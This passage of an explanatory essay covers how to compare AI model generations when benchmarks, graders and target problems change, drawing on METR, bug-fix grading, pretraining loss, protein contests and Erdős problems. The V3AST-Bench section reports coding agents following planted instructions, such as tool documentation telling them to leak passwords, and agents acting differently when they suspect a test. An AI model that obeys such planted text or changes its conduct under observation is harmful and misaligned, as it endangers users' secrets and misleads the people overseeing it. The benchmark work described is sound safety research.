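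| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (minutes) | 56 | 56 | 59 | 57 |
| o3 (minutes) | 94 | 116 | 78 | 119 |
| o3's horizon divided by GPT-4o's | 10 | 19 | 13 | 24 |

In both programs, the new tasks lowered GPT-4o's result, barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and raised o3's. They nearly doubled o3's lead over GPT-4o, although neither model had changed. The exact factor is uncertain because METR rounds some figures to whole minutes and the margins of error are wide. For example, o3's horizon on the first suite in Vivaria could have been anywhere from 49 to 171 minutes. The two suites share most of their tasks, so results from two entirely separate suites could easily differ more.

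METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The human times may also matter, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If its estimates are too high, the strongest models seem to handle longer tasks than they can, while a model like GPT-4 is hardly affected because it fails nearly all of those tasks.

The new suite also made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the yearly growth factor from about 4.6 to 6.9, though the two trends use slightly different sets of models. A forum post also titled *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimate the most relevant news in the update. That estimate may well be the better one, because METR considers version 1.1 an improvement, but the speed-up came from remeasuring existing models.

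Of the 33 models with results on the first suite, 19 have no new estimate. Some were too far behind the best models to matter, and others were no longer available. METR ran two models on the new tasks shortly before their owner withdrew them. For the trend since 2019, it had to combine old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new results for later models. This kind of mixture is misleading for o3 and GPT-5, but here the doubling time was 196 days either way.

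Changes to the statistical analysis can also change results. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and 4o4-ai reports that this cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of early models by less. Comparing an older model's result from before the correction with a newer model's result from after it would understate the newer model's gain.

### Crash tests and developers' tests

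The same code can pass one grading method and fail another. Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs, most of them security problems, from 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. They asked three Claude models to fix each bug, always in the same harness, and graded the fixes in two main ways. The crash test checks whether the input that triggered the bug still triggers it. The developers' tests, which the project's programmers added when they fixed the bug, check whether the program behaves as intended on similar inputs.

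For example, the `range` function in the programming language PHP crashed when it received a number and an empty list. One possible fix rejects every risky combination of inputs. It passes the crash test, but it fails the developers' test because it also rejects a number combined with text, which PHP is supposed to accept.

| Model | Passed the crash test | Passed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
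| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 of 112 (77.7%) | 49 (43.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 54 (48.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 68 (60.7%) |

Le and colleagues conclude that developers' test results improve much more slowly than crash test results, but their figures support this only when improvement is measured as the share of failures eliminated. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, failures fell by 56% on the crash test, which is close to saturation, and by 30% on the developers' tests. The score on the stricter developers' tests rose more than the crash score, both in points (16.9 against 12.5) and as a ratio (1.39 against 1.16).

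If testers switched from crash tests to developers' tests between the two models, they would record a fall from 77.7% to 60.7%, or 19 fewer bugs. The real change on the developers' tests was a gain of the same size.

The larger gain on the developers' tests may be partly due to memorization. These tests sometimes require a particular choice that isn't in the bug report, like the `edit_only` parameter in Django. A model trained on the official fix can reproduce the developers' choice. All 112 bugs are public, and Opus 4.7 is the newest of the three models, so it is the most likely to have trained on the fixes. It also belongs to a larger and more expensive class of Claude models than the two Sonnets, so the difference isn't only between generations.

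The information a model is given in the test harness can affect its score as much as the model's generation does. When Le and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.0 the short program that triggers each of the 62 Go bugs, its crash score rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, while its score on the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

Grading can also fail for mechanical reasons. In one case, a model fixed the bug correctly and added a test to a file that the grader later tried to edit. The two edits conflicted, so the developers' test never ran and the grader recorded a failure. Conflicts like this affected up to about 32% of the cases in a full run, and the team's harness now restores the affected files before making its own edits. Without that step, a newer model could score lower just because it writes more tests.

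### Comparing models on tasks both can do

Some measurements, such as code quality, make sense only for tasks that a model has completed, and a newer model usually completes different ones. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) examines whether newer models write cleaner and more efficient code. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133. If Opus's extra tasks needed more complicated fixes, its average code would look worse even if it wrote better code for the same task. The paper therefore compares the two models only on the 71 tasks both solved, and does the same for a pair of DeepSeek models. The newer model's code showed no consistent improvement in quality in either pair.

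Opus 4.6 failed 37, or a third, of the tasks that Sonnet 4 solved. Chance and a spending limit of $0.50 per task may account for many of these failures. Even so, the set of solved tasks changed considerably more than one can tell from the totals.

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how safely coding agents behave, uses a more elaborate version of this idea. Each of its 212 programming tasks contains a danger, such as instructions in a tool's documentation that would make the agent leak passwords. An agent too weak to reach the danger would cause no harm and look safe, so each task has a harmless twin that involves much the same work. The agent gets four attempts at each version, and a dangerous task counts towards its safety score only if the agent completes the harmless twin all four times. The task is then scored as unsafe if the agent causes harm in any of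 its four attempts at the dangerous version.

Because each model's score covers only the tasks whose twins it completed, two generations may be scored on different tasks. Feng and colleagues avoid this by comparing Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 only on combinations of task and harness that qualified for both models. On these, the share of unsafe tasks was 40.4 percentage points lower for Opus 4.8 when the danger was in files or other material the model came across, and 20.6 points lower when it was in the user's request.

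In the matched figures, Opus 4.8 behaved more safely than Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, but the comparison covers only work that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably. It also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the two models may differ in general ability, in other parts of their training and in how readily they notice that someone is testing them. Feng and colleagues warn that noticing a test can bias the results in either direction, since an agent that suspects a safety test may become overly cautious, while one that suspects a test of skill may take more risks to finish.

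Even when the tasks are matched, a change of harness can distort the comparison. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused harm on 28% of its qualifying tasks in a simple harness and on 77% in OpenAI's Codex, a larger gap than the one between the two Claude generations.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A measure without tasks or graders might seem to avoid all these problems. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published how well OpenAI's models predict text after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. The measure is the *loss*, also called log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, testers look up the probability that the model gave to each token of a text before seeing it, and average the negative logarithms:

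loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it), summed over all N tokens

A lower loss means better prediction. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

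Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, and found a sharp break. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI has probably scored its older and later models on the same text. If it had tested the later models on more repetitive, predictable code, the loss could have fallen without any improvement in the models, and the older models would have needed new scores on that code for a fair comparison. Cotra and Denain describe the text as "a fixed held-out dataset" from OpenAI's own codebase, meaning that OpenAI kept it out of training. The figure for GPT-3.5 also refers to the "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that OpenAI went back and scored the old model on the present text.

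But the models may not have split the text in the same way. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose GPT-4 splits a text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. A model that predicts the text equally well but splits it into 950 tokens would have an average loss of 910 / 950, or about 0.96, and would look worse only because its tokens are longer.

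If that happened, it would have hidden some of the earlier progress. On the fitted line, the loss fell by only about 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and February 2026. Adding back a hidden 0.05 would make the early fall about 0.12 and reduce the acceleration from seven times to about four. The 5% difference in token count is an example, and the real difference could be larger or smaller. Since the switch came long before 2026, it can't explain why the loss has fallen so fast since February, unless OpenAI has changed tokenizers again.

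Changes in the training data are harder to correct for. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on datasets from different years and chose not to compare them by their loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on its code would fall by more than their general improvement would explain. AI models may also have written some of the test code, and newer models might predict AI-written code especially well. There is also little held-out text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement.

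gw (2026) offers another, more ordinary explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast fall in losses is real, but it is partly catching up and may not last. The published losses fit this explanation about as well as they fit a lasting acceleration.

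Even an accurate loss would miss much of the difference between generations. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far better at most tasks. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that nearly all of that improvement came from later training, which this measure leaves out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much loss misses for openly available models. Among models with equal loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast as for the best open models overall, whether Ivanov measured the loss on code or on web pages.

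## Science: new proteins to predict and problems already solved

Biologists faced changing targets long before language models existed, in contests to predict the functions and shapes of proteins. A contest is fair only if nobody has published the answers, so every round has to use new proteins. Mathematicians who test AI on open problems have a similar difficulty, because a problem that one model solves is no longer open for the next.

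### Old and new predictions for the same proteins

CAFA, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation, began in 2010 as a contest for software that predicts what proteins do. The organizers published the sequences of proteins whose functions nobody had established by experiment, and research groups submitted predictions before a deadline. The organizers waited some months for laboratories to publish new experiments, then scored the predictions for the proteins whose functions those experiments had established. Contamination was hardly possible, because the answers didn't exist when the groups made their predictions.

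The second round, in 2013 and 2014, evaluated 126 methods from 56 groups. By then the proteins had changed, and so had the standard vocabulary of functions (the Gene Ontology) and the databases of known functions that the methods learn from. Jiang, Oron and colleagues (2016), in *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods*, dealt with each change separately:

- They had kept the predictions from the first round. Some of the proteins in that round still had no known function three years later and then gained one in 2014, so Jiang and colleagues could score the old and the new predictions on the same proteins. There were 357 of these for molecular function (what a protein does chemically) and 699 for biological process (the larger job it contributes to).
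- They counted only functions that appeared in both the 2011 and the 2013 version of the vocabulary.
- They ran two simple baselines, once with the 2011 database and once with the 2014 one. One baseline, Naïve, predicts each function according to how common it is in the database. The other, BLAST, looks for similar proteins in the database and copies their functions. Neither method changed, so any change in their scores had to come from the database.

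The score is F1, the same measure that researchers use for tracing bugs to commits. Here precision is the share of predicted functions that are correct, and recall is the share of true functions that the method predicted:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each method's score is the highest F it reaches at any confidence threshold. To check whether differences could be due to chance, Jiang and colleagues repeated every comparison on 10,000 random resamplings of the proteins.

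The top methods of the second round all beat their counterparts from the first. The baselines did not improve, except that BLAST did slightly better on biological process with the newer database. That exception makes sense because the database had grown by a third for biological process, from 31,282 to 41,959 proteins, but had shrunk by 8% for molecular function. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the methods had improved and that larger databases could not explain the whole difference.

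This is good evidence, but the baselines are an imperfect control. BLAST only copies functions from similar proteins, and a more sophisticated method may gain more from the same new data. Stored predictions can't show how much more, but rerunning the first-round programs with the 2014 database would have measured it directly. Progress slowed in the third round. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction*, found slight improvement for molecular function and biological process, and none for predicting where in the cell a protein works.

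### Were the proteins easier this time?

CASP is an older contest for predicting the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Its organizers look for proteins whose structures will soon be public but aren't yet. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* describes the seventh round, when most targets came from large laboratories that had already solved the structures. The public database held each structure back for three weeks. Leaks had been a particular problem in the sixth round, but there were very few under this arrangement.

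CASP can't easily score old predictions on new proteins, because the groups in earlier rounds never saw those proteins. According to *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13*, this makes progress hard to judge because the proteins vary in difficulty from round to round, and since the eleventh round they had tended to be much larger. Better methods can also make later improvements harder to show. The organizers divide proteins into sections and score each one. If a group has correctly predicted how two neighboring parts fit together, the organizers may treat those parts as one larger, harder section.

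For the thirteenth round, the assessors compared results at equal levels of difficulty, which they estimated partly from how much of a protein resembles structures already known. Some forecasting scores adjust for the difficulty of questions in a similar way. The assessors of the sixteenth round, in 2024, used a program as the yardstick instead. They looked at how ColabFold, which had changed little since the previous round, did on both sets of proteins. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* gives these results for single proteins, on a scale from 0 to 100:

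| | CASP15 | CASP16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best group | 71.6 | 77.4 | +5.8 |
| ColabFold | 64.7 | 72.2 | +7.5 |
| Best group's lead | 6.9 | 5.2 | −1.7 |

The best score rose by 5.8 points, but ColabFold's rose more, which suggests that the proteins were easier to predict. The assessment reports a "lack of obvious progress".

ColabFold had changed a little, though, because it used newer databases and newer versions of its AlphaFold models. If these updates were worth x points, easier proteins would account for the other 7.5 − x, and the best group's own improvement would be 5.8 − (7.5 − x), or x − 1.7. So the best group improved only if the updates to ColabFold were worth more than 1.7 points. This assumes that easier proteins raise both scores equally, which may not be true of methods this close to the maximum score.

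For groups of proteins that bind to each other, the best score rose from 0.55 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* used ColabFold in the same way and found moderate progress.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website since 2023, and AI companies now use the collection as an informal test. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August 2026.

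The easier problems disappear from the open list first, much as the easier bugs did from curl. Bloom hoped for this when he started, because clearing up the obscure problems would leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". New problems also join the list, which grew from almost 1,000 in August 2025 to 1,217 a year later, so two models that try "the open Erdős problems" a few months apart may get rather different sets.

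A problem can also leave the open list without a new solution, because "open" may only mean that Bloom hasn't seen a solution. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two young enthusiasts, announced an AI solution to problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977. In January the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody found an earlier solution.

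The same thing has happened in larger projects. In January a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 problems marked as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. Counting all thirteen as solved by AI would more than triple the number of problems it solved. Finding an old proof is useful, but it mostly tests how well a model searches or recalls the literature.

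| Reported in 2026 | System | Attempted | Solved anew | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind, with Gemini | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | Google DeepMind's agent | 353 statements of Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 68 difficult Erdős problems | 2 | 2.9% |
| October | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 4,000 problems from all of mathematics | 372, fully or partly | 9.3% |

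The rate rises about sixteenfold from January to October. AI certainly got better at mathematics during the year, but the table can't show by how much, because each row has a different set of problems. The unit being counted changes too. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, note that DeepMind's nine statements in May belong to only seven problems, two of which are still open because the agent settled just a part or a variant.

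The October figures come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI classes 63% of the 372 results as full solutions. That is about 234, or 5.9% of the problems it gave the model. Leech and colleagues note that even the 9.3% rate for all 372 results is well below the 45% that OpenAI had reported in an earlier announcement. If the 45% came from an easier or smaller selection of problems, the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

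Many announcements give no success rate. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presents "a selection of ten results" by an early version of Astra. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on this kind of evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

### How one solution helps with the next

A published solution in mathematics often contains a method that works on other problems, whereas fixing one bug in curl rarely helps anyone find another. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, later used related techniques to disprove one version of another old Erdős conjecture.

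The October release shows the same thing on a larger scale. One result is that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Four other papers in the release cite this result. Another paper answers a famous question about equations with fractional solutions, and its proof depends on two more new results from the release.

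A model trained after October can learn all these methods, so it may solve problems that its predecessor couldn't, even if it is no better at working out new ideas. This would make the newer model look better, whereas the loss of easy problems makes it look worse. Users may not care where the improvement comes from, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the newer model reasons better.

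Merely having learned that someone has solved a problem can help a model solve it. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. A newer model trained on text about the solution wouldn't need this prompting. It might also have learned whether a conjecture turned out to be true or false. Mathematicians had generally believed the unit distance conjecture, so a model that had learned it was false would have a considerable head start in looking for a counterexample.

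### Five models on the same 68 problems

In one good case, older models were given problems that a newer model solved. In August 2026, Bloom chose the open Erdős problems he thought most interesting and difficult, and Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark of 68 statements. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours. It has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the grading is the same for every model.

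Adamczewski and Bloom report that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, numbers 74 and 126. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its update, 5.1, solved none. All five models worked on the same list while the problems were open, so neither depletion nor published solutions can explain the difference.

Repeated attempts make it less likely that Astra's two successes against Sol's none were luck, at least for these two problems. Adamczewski and Bloom ran Astra on both again with somewhat different settings. Counting all attempts, it solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four, each time for less than $300. Sol had only one attempt at each problem. If it had a 78% chance of solving each, it would fail at both only about 5% of the time, so it is very probably less reliable than Astra. But a model with a 20% chance on each would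 fail at both 64% of the time. Several more attempts with Sol would show whether it can't solve these problems or just finds them hard.

The budget nearly distorted the comparison. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness used Sol's, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. This let Astra spend up to $572 on a problem. It disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, at a real cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score. Counting it would have raised Astra's total by half.

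With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. These runs cost over $220,000 in all, compared with about $20,000 for the main test. Epoch AI didn't give the older models these extra attempts, so this result shouldn't be compared with their scores of zero.

The Lean requirement can also hide a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the AI proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a theorem that the proof relies on. If Epoch AI moved to a newer version of the library with more theorems, a later model could score higher on the same 68 statements just because it had less to write. The snapshot should therefore include the library version as well as the problems.

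### A list that drops its solved problems

Epoch AI also runs FrontierMath: Open Problems, which grew to 50 problems in July 2026. Their solutions are usually objects that a program can check, such as graphs or polynomials. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI retires a problem once AI has solved it, because a second solution wouldn't be a discovery, and therefore doesn't report a percentage for each model.

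This is reasonable for a list that tracks discoveries, but the remaining problems get harder on average, because models solve the easier ones first and the impossible ones stay on the list. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form. If 10 of the 50 are impossible and models solve 20 of the others, the impossible share of the remaining list rises from 20% to 33%.

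The first problem on this list that AI solved shows why older models should be tested too. Barreto and Price obtained the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.4 could then also solve it, at least some of the time, in Epoch AI's own harness. Opus 4.6 was in use before GPT-5.4 came out, so the problem had been within reach of an existing model, and GPT-5.4 Pro got the credit partly because somebody tried that model first. The harness included web search by July, though, and if it already did when Epoch AI ran these models, they might have found the solution online.

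In July, Epoch AI removed this problem from the list, having decided in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough. Anyone who counts AI solutions from the current list will miss it, which makes the earlier models look worse. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* records other changes that affect such counts:

- In June Epoch AI stopped showing failed attempts on its website, so readers can no longer see there which older models had tried a problem and failed.
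- In July it removed two problems because their checking programs might have missed correct solutions.
- In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI, and relabeled several solutions. Until then, such a problem had counted as solved by humans. Epoch AI suggests counting them as AI solutions if there are only two categories, so the number of AI solutions can rise without anyone solving anything.

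### Why a solved theorem can't be put back

A mathematical problem's statement stays the same after the problem is solved, but the proof becomes public. Testers can restore a fixed bug, but they can't make a public proof unknown again. They can only use models that weren't trained on the proof and stop those models from looking it up.

In Epoch AI's test on 68 Erdős problems, the models have no internet access and work with an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that none of the models tested by October 29 had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, which was before anyone had solved any of the problems.

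This makes cross-application work in only one direction. An older model working offline can still attempt a problem that a newer model has just solved, because the older model's training data predates the solution. A newer model can't fairly attempt a problem that was solved before its own training cutoff.

By October 29, people and AI models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's October release. For models trained after that, Epoch AI plans to drop every problem solved before the model's cutoff and to compare all models on the rest. This removes the contamination, but it also removes the evidence of earlier progress:

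| Model | All 68 problems | The 17 solved by October 29 | The other 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the remaining 51 problems, Astra and Sol are tied at zero. If a model from 2027 solved five of them, it would lead both by five, and nobody could tell from this set that Astra had ever been better than Sol. The old scores on the full list are still valid for comparing the old models with each other, so publishing both sets of scores is better than replacing the old ones.

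A newer model's failures are still informative on solved problems. If it fails at problem 74 even though it may have read the solution, and Astra solved the problem every time without having read it, the newer model is probably weaker at this kind of work.

### Problems whose solutions stay secret

Testers can avoid most of these difficulties by using problems whose answers only they know. CASP used unpublished structures, and FrontierMath's older sets use problems that mathematicians wrote for the benchmark. Models may search the web while working on Tier 4, the hardest set, because its problems aren't public.

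The problems are only partly secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* states that OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, with their solutions, and that Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. It would be suspicious if an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 than on the 20. But with only 20 problems, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points between two models could be due to chance.

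Even a secret, fixed set of problems may need corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected 12 problems in June and removed seven. These changes matter for the comparison in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version and Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10% early in the year, presumably on the old one.

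Most of this gain is not due to the change of version. Opus 4.5 solved less than 10% of the original 48 problems, so at most four. Suppose it would have solved all 12 corrected problems in their new form, and none of its four successes was among the seven problems removed. It would then have solved 16 of the remaining 41, or 39%, and Fable 5 would still lead by 49 points. The true effect of the repairs is probably much smaller, since faulty wording was probably not the only thing that stopped Opus 4.5 on every one of the 12. Other differences between the two tests could still matter.

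The First Proof project uses problems that its contributors had solved in their own research but not published, so every problem has a proof, unlike those on the lists of open problems. The first round had ten problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all of them. In the second round, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty experts grade the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. At least one system received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

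Once the contributors publish their proofs, the problems are little use for testing later models, so each round needs new ones. First Proof therefore has the same weakness as CASP, since a higher pass rate in the next round could just mean that the problems were easier. The organizers could enter one of the second-round systems again, unchanged, and use it as CASP used ColabFold, though the experts would then have ten more proofs to grade.

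## Separating the model's gain from the target's change

Cross-application means running each model on the other model's version of the target, which adds two results to the usual two. In the invented codebase, the later version has 80 easy bugs and 95 hard ones. In one attempt, the old model would find an average of 64 + 4.75 = 68.75 of these bugs.

| | Old code | New code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
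| Old model | 85 | 68.75 | −16.25 |
| New model | 125 | 104.5 | −20.5 |
| Gain | 40 | 35.75 | |

The published counts, 85 and 104.5, differ by only 19.5. But the new model finds at least 35 more bugs than the old one on either version of the code.

### Splitting the raw change

Let O₁ and O₂ be the old model's results on the old and new code, and N₁ and N₂ the new model's. The raw change, N₂ − O₁, then splits into two parts:

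model effect = ½ × [(N₁ − O₁) + (N₂ − O₂)] = ½ × (40 + 35.75) = 37.875

target effect = ½ × [(O₂ − O₁) + (N₂ − N₁)] = ½ × (−16.25 − 20.5) = −18.375

The two add up to 19.5. Because the code changed, the published counts reflect only a little over half of the new model's gain. This calculation works only if all four cells use the same harness, budget and grading.

Taking the average is a convention. Someone could instead change the model first, going from 85 to 125 and then to 104.5, and report the model's gain as 40. If they changed the code first, going from 85 to 68.75 and then to 104.5, the model's gain would be 35.75. Testers who have only three of the four cells must use whichever order those cells allow.

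The target effect of about −18 is the sum of two larger, opposing effects. Testers can measure each one by running both models on a middle version, the old code with the fixes but without the new features. On that version, the old model would find 20.75 bugs and the new one 47.5. Averaged over the two models, the fixes reduce the number of bugs found by 70.9, and the new code increases it by 52.5.

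### Which snapshot answers which question

Testing the new model on the old code shows what it would have found if it had been available for the first search. That result is more useful to someone whose program no AI model has searched yet. Testing it on the new code shows what it would add today, which matters more to a maintainer who already uses the old model and is wondering whether to pay for the new one.

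The new model finds 1.47 times as many bugs as the old model in the old code and 1.52 times as many in the new code. The ratio is higher in the new code because hard bugs are a slightly larger share of the total. It would be 1.19 if the code had only easy bugs and 6 if it had only hard ones. No single ratio describes the gain on all code, so testers should say which snapshot they used and, if they can, give results for each kind of bug.

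Contamination mostly affects the new model's result on the old code. If memorized training data adds 10 finds there, the model effect rises by 5 and the target effect falls by 5, which overstates both the model's gain and how much harder the code became. If testers suspect contamination, the gain on the new code is a safer estimate of the model's improvement.

### Would the old model miss the same bugs again?

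The figure of 68.75 assumes that the old model has a new chance of finding each bug, including those it missed the first time. If it misses those bugs again, it finds none of the 115 surviving bugs and only 48 of the 60 new ones. The new model's advantage on the new code then rises from 1.52 times to 2.18 times, even though the two published counts have not changed.

Real models are probably somewhere in between. HoF-Bench's repeated scans showed that chance often determines whether a model finds a bug, but a model may also have blind spots that persist however many times it tries. Running the old model on the old code a second time helps distinguish the two. If its misses were due to chance, the second run would find about 64 of the original 85 bugs and 21 that the first run missed, whereas if they were due to fixed blind spots, it would find none of the missed bugs.

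### Shared items and the 1986 reading test

If testers can't rerun the old model, they can include some of the old items in the new test. The comparison then uses only these shared, or *anchor*, items:

gain = average over the anchors of (new model's score in the new test − old model's score in the old test)

The key assumption is that each anchor is exactly as hard in the second test as in the first. The anchors also have to stay secret.

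Bugs that are still in the code make poor anchors because they are the ones the old model missed. In the invented codebase, a rerun of the old model would find 20.75 of those bugs and the new model would find 47.5, a ratio of 2.29. Testers need to choose anchors without looking at either model's results. Restored bugs like those Magma uses could work if testers choose them this way.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils to follow national trends, provides a warning about anchors. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) describe results that suggested a substantial fall in reading among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling and scaling as explanations, but not changes in the way NAEP ran the test. They found that the existing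 data were not enough to estimate the effect of those changes.

A panel of 15 experts then looked at what had changed. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP gave the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and asked pupils more background questions. The panel thought these changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected that the 1984 scores had been too high, because a temporary rise in dropouts may have removed some weak 17-year-olds from the sample. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, dissented because she thought the decline was real, and she blamed changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics.

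NAEP tested pupils again in 1988 to settle the matter and published the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990). According to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), the report concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drop probably arose because NAEP asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The quick recovery makes Chall's explanation less likely, since teaching seldom changes that fast, though the report described the results as "not fully understood".

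The report's motto was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It recommended using new items to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive tests.

For an AI model, an item's context includes the surrounding code, the tools and the time limit. Small edits near a vulnerability have changed whether an agent finds it. An anchor bug moved to a new release may therefore be easier or harder to find there, and the only way to tell is to rerun the old model on the new release.

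### Estimating the difficulty of each question

Forecasting tests can't easily use anchors, because a question about the future is of little use once everyone knows the answer. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives models 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks, so models released a year apart may not have answered any of the same questions.

The choice of questions can affect forecasting scores far more than the choice of model. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026), a study of seven models, attributes 85.2% of the variance in scores to the question and 0.5% to the model.

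ForecastBench measures accuracy with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the benchmark's correction for difficulty:

adjusted score = (p − o)² − γ + average γ

Here γ is the difficulty of the question. Half the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and for these γ is the Brier score of the market's own price. The other half come from data series such as share prices. For those, the institute estimates γ with a *fixed-effects model*, which fits a number for every forecaster and every question at the same time:

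Brier score of forecaster m on question j = a(m) + γ(j) + chance

Suppose lower scores are better, and an old model scores 0.12 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.10, while a new model scores 0.14 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.15. The new model looks worse, but its questions were harder. To adjust for this, we subtract the average difficulty of each model's questions from its score and add the overall average difficulty, 0.125. The old model's adjusted score is 0.145 and the new model's is 0.115, so the new model is better by 0.03.

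The formula assumes that a harder question raises every forecaster's score by the same amount. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that this doesn't hold across 423,396 forecasts of market questions. When the market's Brier score rises by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67. The formula subtracts the full unit, so it overstates the average forecaster's skill on hard questions.

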